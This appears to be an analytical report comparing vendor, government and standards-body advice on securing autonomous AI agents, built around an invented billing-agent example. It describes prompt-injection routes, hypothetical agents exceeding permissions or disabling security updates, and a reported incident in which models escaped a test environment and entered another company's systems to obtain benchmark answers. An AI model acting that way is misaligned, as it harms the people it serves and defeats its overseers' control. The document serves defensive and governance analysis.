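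The billing agent reads emails from strangers, has access to the customer database, and can change records. Under Meta's rule, it should not run overnight unsupervised, because it combines all three.

The company could stop the agent from reading emails, so that it corrected invoices only from internal records. Customers can write in some of those records too, for example in the comment box on a cancellation form, so the company would also have to filter records by who wrote them, as Meta suggests for an internal coding agent. Having someone approve the changes in the morning would also work. Taking away the agent's access to customer data would satisfy the rule, but the agent could then no longer correct invoices.

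Because the rule applies to a single session, the company could also split the work between two sessions. The first would read the complaints and fill in a form with an invoice number and a reason from a fixed list. The second would start fresh, without seeing the emails, and use the form to correct the invoice. The form would have to exclude free text, which might contain a hidden instruction.

Suppose the company chooses to keep emails away from the agent. The agent then finds the accounts of a mother and her daughter, both listed as J. Alvarez at the same address. It mistakes them for duplicates, merges them and deletes the older one. The agent had only two of the three properties, and nobody attacked it. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege but does not replace it. A credential without permission to delete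 accounts would have prevented the deletion.

In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent can change some production systems with minimal human intervention and still satisfy Meta's rule, as long as it reads only trusted data. Anthropic warned Mythos Preview's users about very similar deployments. The two companies can both be right, because Meta was addressing attackers and Anthropic was addressing reckless models, but a customer who had read only Meta's advice might think the agent was safe to run unsupervised.

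Meta expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, including background work in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The night run is one example. Meta is researching AI supervisors for such cases. An AI supervisor can also make mistakes, so it would bring back some of the uncertainty the rule was designed to remove.

### Whether customers can carry these duties

Google Cloud sums up the vendors' case by telling customers, "You're the expert in the security and regulatory requirements for your business". Google can't tell whether a database contains test accounts or the only record of who has paid, and few customers would want it to look through their files to find out.

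The vendors can also reply that the most important controls don't require understanding the model. AWS's security box works the same way whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake. A company that removes an agent's permission to delete accounts doesn't need to know how often the model would have used it. Microsoft also argues that companies short of security staff can hand some duties to a provider and focus their staff on the rest.

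A company too short of staff to keep its own servers updated is unlikely to define an agent's normal behaviour and monitor for departures from it. SoftwareOne argues that shared responsibility works in the cloud because enterprises know their duties and have built the capabilities to meet them. As a reseller, it has some interest in customers feeling unprepared, but it is right that a company can't acquire those capabilities by reading a table of responsibilities. Vendors can also assume too much of their customers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examined one proprietary agent platform and found few restrictions, because it was built on the assumption that users would add safeguards before serious use.

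Checking the model is harder still. CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour among the risks of buying a finished AI product. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions for security staff. The billing company could easily find out whether its agent has its own login or keeps a log, but it could do little more than repeat the vendor's claims when asked about the model's built-in protection against prompt injection. Google recommends discussing the results with a security professional and disclaims liability for any use of the assessment.

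CoSAI proposes that vendors take on more accountability as agents become more autonomous. When a person starts each action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable for it. Once an agent carries out approved plans or works within guardrails under supervision, accountability shifts to the application developer. For agents that work largely alone, the company that provides the agent platform shares accountability with the developer, though the customer's organisation is still accountable for the boundaries it set. At the highest level of autonomy, CoSAI recommends that customers get the provider's accountability written into the contract.

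In Amazon's matrix, by contrast, greater autonomy means more work for the customer. The two approaches are compatible if the customer builds the limits and the vendor is responsible for what the agent does within them. Matt Saner, who co-wrote the AWS post on the matrix, also serves on CoSAI's governing board. CoSAI noted in May that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI.

CoSAI's approach might still do little for the billing company. If the company built the agent itself on a vendor's platform, it is also the application developer, so much of the accountability would move from its billing department to its software team. The company would benefit more if it had bought a finished agent, or if the platform provider had agreed in the contract to take a share of the accountability.

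Vendors could close part of the gap in expertise by turning their advice into settings. AWS describes its matrix as a "mental model" and leaves customers to work out which controls they lack. A small company would get more from a Scope 2 setting that required approval for every change and prevented the agent from deleting anything. The setting would also warn the company plainly what else it needed before turning the setting off.

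## The joint government guidance of May 2026, compared with vendors' advice

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate hosts (CISA 2026). Unlike the vendors, the agencies do not sell AI agents, and their advice is generally more cautious than what vendors tell their customers.

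The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, especially organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. It is advice, not regulation. The agencies describe it as general material and accept no liability for losses from relying on it, much as Google does for its self-assessment.

Several of the agencies have since added to the joint guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and last modified it in September. The Australian and British agencies published further advice over the summer, after AI models broke out of their test environments.

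### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, so nobody is alerted.

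Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. The agencies' example is the customer-support agent with the compromised scheduling component. The agent should have rechecked permissions at every request.

To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, although the insider has no authority over the logs. Even without an attacker, an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

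Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, so an engineer who checked each agent separately might find nothing seriously wrong. In the scenario, a small coordination flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

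Accountability risk is the risk that an organisation will be unable to explain an error afterwards or say who was responsible. For example, if several agents together approve a payment that they shouldn't have, each may have made only a small part of the decision, and the records may be scattered across different logs.

The agencies don't estimate how often these scenarios occur, so a customer can't use them to decide which danger to spend the most on. The scenarios are more useful for suggesting questions about a particular system. The billing company, for instance, could ask whether its system checks the agent's permissions at every request or only when the night run starts.

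### What the agencies recommend

The agencies first want organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. An organisation might handle the task another way, or drop the process if it has little value. Vendors sell agents, so they have a reason not to emphasise this advice.

In the introduction, the agencies say that organisations using agents should do so "only" for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but in the conclusion they recommend "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. When it launched the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) more clearly advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. The agencies probably intend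 this gradual approach, but someone who read only the introduction would take away a much stricter rule, a problem shared by Anthropic's two warnings about Mythos Preview.

The agencies don't define "low-risk" either. They tell organisations to classify each action by its likely impact, its probability and whether it can be reversed, but they set no thresholds. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that in September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for more research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are in fact low-risk. Chismon was discussing automated cyber defence, where specialists make these judgements, and a small company would find them harder to make.

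A case from Australia shows that the label "low-risk" can mislead. Someone asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 11 August by extending the low-risk rule to individuals. But booking a gym class already sounds low-risk. The risk came from what the agent could change, so customers should probably judge an agent's access before its task.

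The agencies tell organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished, and say agents should be prevented from changing their own privileges.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this can exempt itself. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a human for high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake, so I would put much more weight on the human's approval.

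The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of every authorised agent. An organisation should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running and deny access to any unlisted ones. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the logs show which one acted, and no agent should be able to alter those logs. That restriction would have prevented the insider in the patching scenario from using the agent to remove the evidence.

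### Who has to do what

The agencies address their guidance to developers, vendors and operators but don't define these terms. An operator is roughly what a vendor would call a customer. The advice for each stage of an agent's lifecycle is meant for a specific set of readers.

| Stage | Main readers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Agent registry; separate identities; ways for people to interrupt a task |
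| Development | Developers and vendors | Adversarial testing; built-in logs; checks on outside components |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Gradual increases in autonomy; safe defaults; isolation |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Human approval; continuous monitoring; reviews of privileges |

The introduction sets out the low-risk rule and the ban on broad access for every organisation that adopts agents. Responsibility for following them lies mostly with customers, who choose the task and issue the credentials.

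The division is least helpful at the deployment and operation stages, where the agencies give vendors and operators the same list. The billing company can't enforce a rule that deletions need approval if the product has no setting for it. It also can't make a vendor-hosted agent prove that it is running unmodified code, another recommendation for the operation stage. CoSAI's framework would be easier for a customer to use in a negotiation because it assigns each party responsibility for its own part of a failure.

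The number of recommendations is also a problem. The four stages contain more than 100, from writing clear objectives to running cryptographic checks before every privileged action. A bank could assign a team to them, but a ten-person company needs to know which few to do first.

The NCSC's own summary suits such a company better. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre wants organisations to decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. If they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, "it is not ready for deployment". Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reports that the centre also holds people responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, its safeguards and the consequences. The customer largely makes those decisions, so the NCSC's position on responsibility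 is close to the vendors'.

A company that buys an agent can turn the advice into questions for the vendor. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026) suggests asking what the agent can reach on the network, whose identity it uses, what it logs and how to turn it off.

### The advice compared

The vendors' columns below combine recommendations with product defaults, because customers encounter both.

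| Item | Agencies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks; a limited pilot | Auto mode in Claude Code; manual mode for sensitive work | Test the agent first; Codex starts in a sandbox | A finished product before a custom one | Scope 1 or 2, in which the agent only suggests or waits for approval |
| Access | Never broad or unrestricted; temporary credentials | Think carefully about tools and data; read-only access where possible | The minimum a task requires | The customer controls who has access | Fixed limits outside the model |
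| Approval | A person, for high-impact actions | A classifier for most requests in auto mode; a person for high-stakes production changes | A person for every tool operation in custom agents and every purchase by Dots | The customer decides what agents may do | A person for high-consequence actions, relaxed as the record improves |
| Monitoring | Continuous, including internal processes | Users watch for suspicious actions in Cowork | Administrators watch for prompt injection; OpenAI monitors most deployments | The customer monitors for prompt injection | Full session logs; anomaly detection for the most autonomous agents |
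| Reversal of actions | Put reversibility before efficiency | Manual approval in Cowork if an action is hard to undo | Codex's reviewer should block destructive actions that risk irreversible damage | Not among the four duties customers always keep | Kill switches, which stop a run but don't undo it |
| Reporting of incidents | An incident plan and a contact line | Has disclosed two incidents involving its own agents | Has notified over 100 organisations of its agents' unauthorised activity | Not among the four duties | Not one of the matrix's six areas |
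| Uses to avoid | Sensitive or higher-risk tasks, at least at first | Work where a reckless step could do hard-to-reverse harm, for Mythos Preview | High-risk or privacy-sensitive uses, in Altman's 2025 advice | Building a model without deep expertise | No scope ruled out; more controls at each one |

The agencies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon agree most closely on access. They all recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, for much the same reasons.

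The advice on reversing an agent's actions is less detailed. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, but their rollback mechanism restores only an agent's earlier behaviour, not the data it has damaged, and they don't mention backups. If the billing agent began a mass deletion, Amazon's kill switch would stop it partway through, but the company using the agent would still need a copy of the deleted accounts.

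Reporting is the weakest item. The agencies advise organisations to prepare and test a response plan and to share threat information with trusted partners, but they don't say which agent failures to report or how quickly. The Anthropic and OpenAI entries in the table, which come from TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, describe what the two companies did about their own incidents, not what they ask of customers. If an agent merges the wrong accounts at one company, other companies may never find out. The same article quotes a British minister saying that a coming cybersecurity bill will probably cover AI incident reporting.

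### The disagreement over defaults

Amazon's written advice is close to the agencies'. Both want an organisation to start with little autonomy and add more as evidence accumulates. Some products conflict more sharply with the agencies' guidance because their defaults give agents more autonomy. Claude Code starts in auto mode, and Dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers, so customers have to act if they want less autonomy.

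The agencies urge caution mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. They write that existing evaluations vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions, and that models may behave differently when tested. Anthropic's system cards support both points. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, so a mistake may spread before anyone sees it. Until testing improves, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

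The July incident at OpenAI strengthened their case. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI had asked a group of models to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, got onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. The directorate stresses that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released agent would misbehave, but good evidence that a capable model can get through a barrier its owners trusted.

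In August the NCSC advised organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can fail or be bypassed (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Auto mode's classifier is one such safeguard. Anthropic also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, so the NCSC and Anthropic disagree more about whether customers should start with the classifier than about how good it is.

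The vendors' best reply is that a cautious default protects people only if they pay attention to it. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Constant prompts may also lead users to turn off checking altogether, as many did by starting sessions in bypass mode. If users would otherwise choose bypass mode, auto mode is the more cautious default. Amazon also warns against requiring approval for everything.

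This is a strong argument against asking for approval at every step, but the agencies mostly reserve approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. The evidence on fatigue comes from people who saw prompt after prompt, and it may not apply to a manager who gets five requests a week, each to delete a customer's account. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans, which also suggests that fatigue may be less of a problem for requests like these.

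The agencies' advice is weak on one of their own examples, outbound network connections. A coding agent may make hundreds of these in a session to download software or read documentation, and a person asked to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. The agencies do not mention this approval fatigue in the May document. The NCSC's August advice works better here because it favours blocking connections by default and listing the permitted ones in advance, so a person can review the list carefully once instead of rushing through hundreds of requests.

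The same approach would resolve much of the wider disagreement. Claude Code's mode for unattended scripts refuses anything the customer hasn't approved in advance, so it produces no approval prompts and gives the agent very little freedom. A vendor that made such a mode the default for business tasks could satisfy the agencies without wearing out its customers. The agent would be less useful at first, and customers would have to spend time deciding what to allow. Vendors may not like that, because they generally earn more when agents do more work. The agencies lose nothing when an agent is kept from doing work it could have done safely.

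I think the agencies have the better default for work such as billing. Anthropic's evidence for auto mode comes from software development and may not carry over to a database of customers' accounts. But the agencies offer no test for when an agent should get more autonomy, beyond "continuous evaluation". Amazon's method of relaxing approval for one type of action at a time would fill that gap.

### The billing agent under each set of advice

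Under the strictest reading of the agencies' advice, the company should not use an agent for billing at all, because customer records and payment disputes are sensitive. The agencies would also want to know why there are so many duplicate accounts. If the sign-up form lets someone open a second account with the same email address, the company could fix the form, leaving few duplicates for an agent to merge.

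Under the gradual reading, the company could begin with a pilot in which the agent checks a copy of the invoices, with names and payment details removed, and lists any errors for the morning. Next, the agent could prepare corrections for an employee to approve. The company might eventually let it make small corrections alone, if its record was good and every change could be undone.

Amazon's advice would lead to much the same start, but it would let the company stop approving merges once the agent had a long enough record of getting them right. The agencies recommend human approval before high-impact actions and mention no point at which it should end. If the agent proposes 200 merges a month and an employee spends two minutes on each, approval takes less than seven hours a month. That time seems worth spending indefinitely, since a wrong merge can mix up two people's payments and personal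 details.

For invoice corrections, however, the vendors' argument for fewer approvals seems right, provided that the company keeps the old invoices and checks a sample of the corrections. In the earlier invented example, a newer model making 1,000 corrections a month caused about $100 of damage. An employee who spent ten seconds approving each correction would need nearly three hours. At $35 an hour, that would cost the company about as much as the mistakes, and the employee would still miss some of them.

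If the company ran its agent through Claude Code and kept the default, the result would be quite different from either plan. The agent could start with the live database, and the classifier would decide on most of its changes, including merges. The company could still withhold the power to delete, but only if it thought to do so. Anthropic's advice on scheduled tasks in Cowork is stricter and would bring the company closer to the agencies' pilot. A company could therefore get cautious or permissive advice from Anthropic, depending on which product's pages it read.

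Even the pilot needs some care once the agent reads customers' complaints. Heaton notes that an agent with read-only access can still leak data, because a hidden instruction can make it put private information into the address of a web page it visits. Heaton also describes four levels of network access in the NCSC's August advice: unrestricted, a list of approved destinations, the AI model's own service only, and none. An agent that only writes a list could work at the third level. This setting would block visits to an attacker's website, but not an attack like the one on Cowork, which went through the vendor's own servers. A company using another vendor should ask whether that vendor has closed this route.

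The night run also falls short of the NCSC's guidance on stopping an agent, which calls for a named person responsible for the agent's operation and, for higher-risk activity, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. Amazon would accept an automatic kill switch, which might cut the agent off after, for example, 50 account changes in ten minutes. But that switch would still allow 49 wrong merges, and slower mistakes might never trigger it. The company could pay someone to monitor the agent overnight, or it could run the agent during office hours, since very few invoices need correcting at night.

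## Independent standards and certification for AI agents

The billing company can limit what its agent can access, but it still has to rely on the vendor's account of how the agent behaves. An independent standard might help by giving both sides a shared list of things to check. A certificate gives more assurance because someone other than the vendor has done some of the checking. So far, most standards that cover agents provide a list but no certification.

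### Five standards and their readers

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It drew on more than 100 experts and wrote the list for "builders, defenders, and decision-makers". The risks include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and agents that go rogue. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that none of the risks is theoretical, and they name an actual failure for six of the ten. They also announced a challenge that would recognise and certify organisations for adopting the list, though it is not obvious what an organisation would have to do to pass.

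In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. The authority asks them to limit an agent's tools and data beforehand, decide where a person must approve its actions, test it, and train the people who use it. These are largely the billing company's own decisions. The framework is voluntary and offers no certification, so a vendor can't use it to prove anything to a buyer.

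ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses and monitors risks. An outside auditor can certify a vendor or a customer. TÜV Rheinland, for example, certified the management system behind an identity-checking platform run by Unico, a Brazilian company, according to Biometric Update's *Unico adds ISO 42001 AI governance certification to identity platform*. The billing company would learn from such a certificate that a vendor has a process for reviewing its agents, but not how often an agent pays a refund it shouldn't.

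The AIUC-1 standard applies to a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), an outside auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts before issuing a certificate.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply and many companies use by choice. NIST is now preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists separate overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

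| Standard | Author | What an outsider can check | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Volunteers from vendors, security firms and public bodies | Whether someone has considered each risk | Companies that build or defend agents |
| Singapore's framework | A government agency | No formal check | Customers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of national standards bodies | How an organisation manages AI | Vendors and customers |
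| AIUC-1 | A start-up, with security leaders from large companies | One agent's controls and behaviour | Mainly vendors |
| NIST's agent overlays | A US government institute, with public comment | Whether each control is in place, once NIST finishes the overlays | Organisations that use agents; developers have their own overlay |

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that sandboxes, short-lived credentials and full logs should come with the platform and "should not require custom engineering". A standard that required vendors to include these protections would protect even customers who had never read the standard.

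### A limit on refunds, from risk to test

Suppose the billing agent can issue refunds, and a complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund $4,000 on a $40 subscription. OWASP, NIST and AIUC would each approach the resulting tool call differently.

The second entry on OWASP's list of AI agent risks is tool misuse, in which an agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. A company that had worried only about attackers would learn that a careless instruction, such as "keep the customer happy", could lead to the same refund as an attack. OWASP also suggests mitigations, but the company has to decide which to adopt and who should check them.

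A control catalogue makes someone responsible for addressing the danger. SP 800-53 already includes least privilege and calls for regular reviews of people's privileges, with each organisation setting the interval. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls from the catalogue, add guidance, and set values such as this interval. An agent overlay could require a review whenever the agent gains a new tool. An assessor could then ask the billing company when the last review took place and who agreed that the agent should issue refunds.

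NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, but in late October 2026 it still described both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only detailed outline it has released covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, and two security companies have already published a guide to applying CIS's controls to agents, including the safe use of tools.

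CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the standard requires safeguards that stop an agent's tool calls from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. Outside experts must also test the calls at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces a version from before AIUC's mid-2026 revisions, adds that the test report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. For example, a tester could send the billing agent 200 fake complaints and count the refunds above the limit.

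A vendor's documentation is more useful for building the limit. AWS advises customers to pause the workflow until a person responds, pass the request to someone else if nobody answers in time, and cap how often each agent can call a tool. The billing company still has to choose the refund limit.

An agent that passes a demanding test can still carry a fair amount of risk. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 adversarial simulations across six areas. If AIUC divided them evenly, each area would get about 830. An agent that passed all 830 could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 280, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, an agent that received 100 hostile emails a month would fall to an attack roughly every three months. AIUC models its scenarios on past failures, so a new kind of attack might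 succeed more often.

The model can also change between tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so an agent that passed in September could have switched models before its next quarterly test.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. He tells buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the billing company connects a payment tool that the auditor never saw, the certificate is weak evidence about how its agent handles refunds.

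### NIST's October guidance: accidents, attacks and identity

The overlays are unfinished, but NIST has published other advice on agents. On 16 October 2026 it released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. Since September, an executive order has required federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one.

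The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection don't count, because the attacker instructed the agent.

The $4,000 refund would therefore fall outside the definition. If the agent found an old administrator's password and used it to finish a merge that its own credential didn't allow, that would be a control incident. Merging a mother's account with her daughter's by mistake probably wouldn't qualify, since the agent would have stayed within its permissions. NIST may cover such mistakes later. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other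 unintended actions.

Some of the ten practices would suit the billing company anyway. One is to plant "canaries", decoys that no legitimate task would touch. The company could leave a fake administrator's password in a shared folder and set off an alarm if anything tried to use it. Another is to replay an incident before restarting the agent, to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.

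However, CISA described the guidance as aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The billing company is therefore not the intended reader. In National Law Review's view, the practices can also apply to deployers and are likely to become a benchmark for reasonable design and deployment. Its description of the document as the first government effort of its kind overlooks the joint guidance that CISA had helped write in May.

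In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece published on 3 December, Parnes (2026) argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is partly fair, because the playbook offers little advice on how a company can defend itself when someone else's agent has entered its systems. The agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. However, the practices are voluntary, so an operator can ignore the request.

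NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, are more relevant to ordinary customers. Like the joint guidance, they call for separate identities and temporary access. They also call for each agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to an earlier paper shaped the principles, and that NIST admits current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. A customer could reasonably ask a vendor which principles its product meets, but not demand that it meet all ten.

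### Who writes the standards

Vendors' employees helped with several of these documents. OWASP's expert reviewers included the leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, specialists from Cisco and Oracle, and Matt Saner, who co-wrote AWS's post on its four scopes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues add that AWS and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats in their own work or build it into their products. When AWS's documentation and OWASP's list give the same advice, they may therefore not be two independent opinions.

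Vendor influence matters less for a list of risks than it would for a test. Professional security testers who break into agents know which risks belong on the list, and a vendor gains little by leaving one off when NIST and the Alan Turing Institute also have reviewers. A vendor would gain much more by influencing a test's pass mark. Sponsors could also have some influence, and BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* reports eight new sponsors for OWASP's generative AI project.

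The Center for Internet Security's agent guide has a more direct commercial connection because two security companies co-wrote it. Astrix Security specialises in securing agents and their credentials, and Cequence Security in protecting applications and the interfaces between them. Their experience is relevant, but a reader should check whether a recommendation requires a product like theirs or whether a database credential with narrower permissions would be enough.

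NIST writes its own guidance but takes a lot of advice from industry. Members of an industry consortium's task group on agents commented on the October practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST set up the group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so some of the companies most likely to have control incidents may have helped shape the advice on handling them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that NIST's wider programme on agents, which began in February, promotes "industry-led" standards.

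AIUC relied more on buyers. The auditing firm Schellman (2026) describes a consortium of more than 60 security leaders, many from very large companies, and credits the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, with helping to develop AIUC-1. Buyers have good reason to want strict tests. But a security chief at a large bank can probably demand extra evidence from a vendor, while a small firm may get only the certificate.

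AIUC's founders also come from the AI industry. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that Rune Kvist was one of Anthropic's first employees and that Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. These connections don't show that Anthropic influences the certificates, but it would help if AIUC explained how it handles agents that run on Claude.

### Certification and insurance

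AIUC's business model raises a more serious problem, because the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business and may win more of it by making audits quick and easy.

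AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This is a good answer if AIUC itself would bear much of the loss. In February 2026 the voice technology company ElevenLabs became the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy in effect, and AIUC announced that "leading insurers" were offering the cover. If those insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC would mainly lose its reputation and future sales, the same things credit rating agencies stood to lose.

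The auditors give some protection against lax testing, but there are few of them. Schellman became the first auditor in February, and BSI, Britain's standards body, audits operational controls for the scheme. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a maker of customer service software.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, may give AI agent certification more outside authority. It governs the widely used SOC 2 reports on service providers' controls. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. However, AIUC was still accrediting the auditors in November, and the scheme would be easier to trust if the AICPA took over that job.

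For now, the billing company should treat an AIUC-1 certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested the agent. It should also ask whose losses any insurance covers. A policy that protects the vendor against claims may be worth little to a customer that has lost its database and can't show the vendor was at fault.

### Missing comparisons and outcomes

Anthropic has complained that nobody can rigorously compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and this is still largely true. It wants NIST to maintain shared benchmarks for such comparisons, and for measuring how reliably agents signal uncertainty. In January, NIST asked companies and researchers how to measure agents' security (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). In July, it launched a programme that evaluates AI models on secret data, so that developers can't train for the test. That addresses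 part of the problem, but an agent's resistance to attack also depends on its harness and tools. AIUC tests the whole agent, but buyers can't tell from two agents' certificates which did better.

There is even less evidence on whether standards prevent harm. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations that follow technically specific standards and those that rely on broader governance. No such study appears to have been published since. Also in March, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, so researchers may not yet agree on how to conduct this kind of study.

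Koyejo nonetheless favours specific technical controls. He compares them to multi-factor authentication, which reduced security breaches in ways that general policies did not. The comparison is plausible for a refund limit, which either blocks a payment or doesn't, but it is harder to apply to a test that an agent passes one month and might fail the next. His lab found that attackers who retrained models could bypass the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57%. This shows that a model's own safeguards can fail, but few people who email the billing company could retrain its model.

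Koyejo co-founded the security company Virtue AI, and the consortium behind AIUC-1 published the briefing that criticises ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's broader risk framework for lacking controls such as checks on tool calls. The criticism is accurate, since both deal with how organisations manage risk. But the benefits Koyejo reports from early adopters, such as faster procurement and easier audits, have more to do with buying and selling agents than with their safety.

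A study that could show whether certification reduces incidents would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of companies have a serious incident with an agent each year and that certification halves the rate. Researchers would need to follow roughly 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the fact that careful companies are probably more willing to seek certification.

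They would also need a consistent way to count incidents. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an October op-ed in Eurasia Review, argues for a common international record of failures and near misses. NIST and its partners have asked operators to report control incidents voluntarily, but those reports would leave out prompt injections and ordinary mistakes, which are probably the billing company's main worries.

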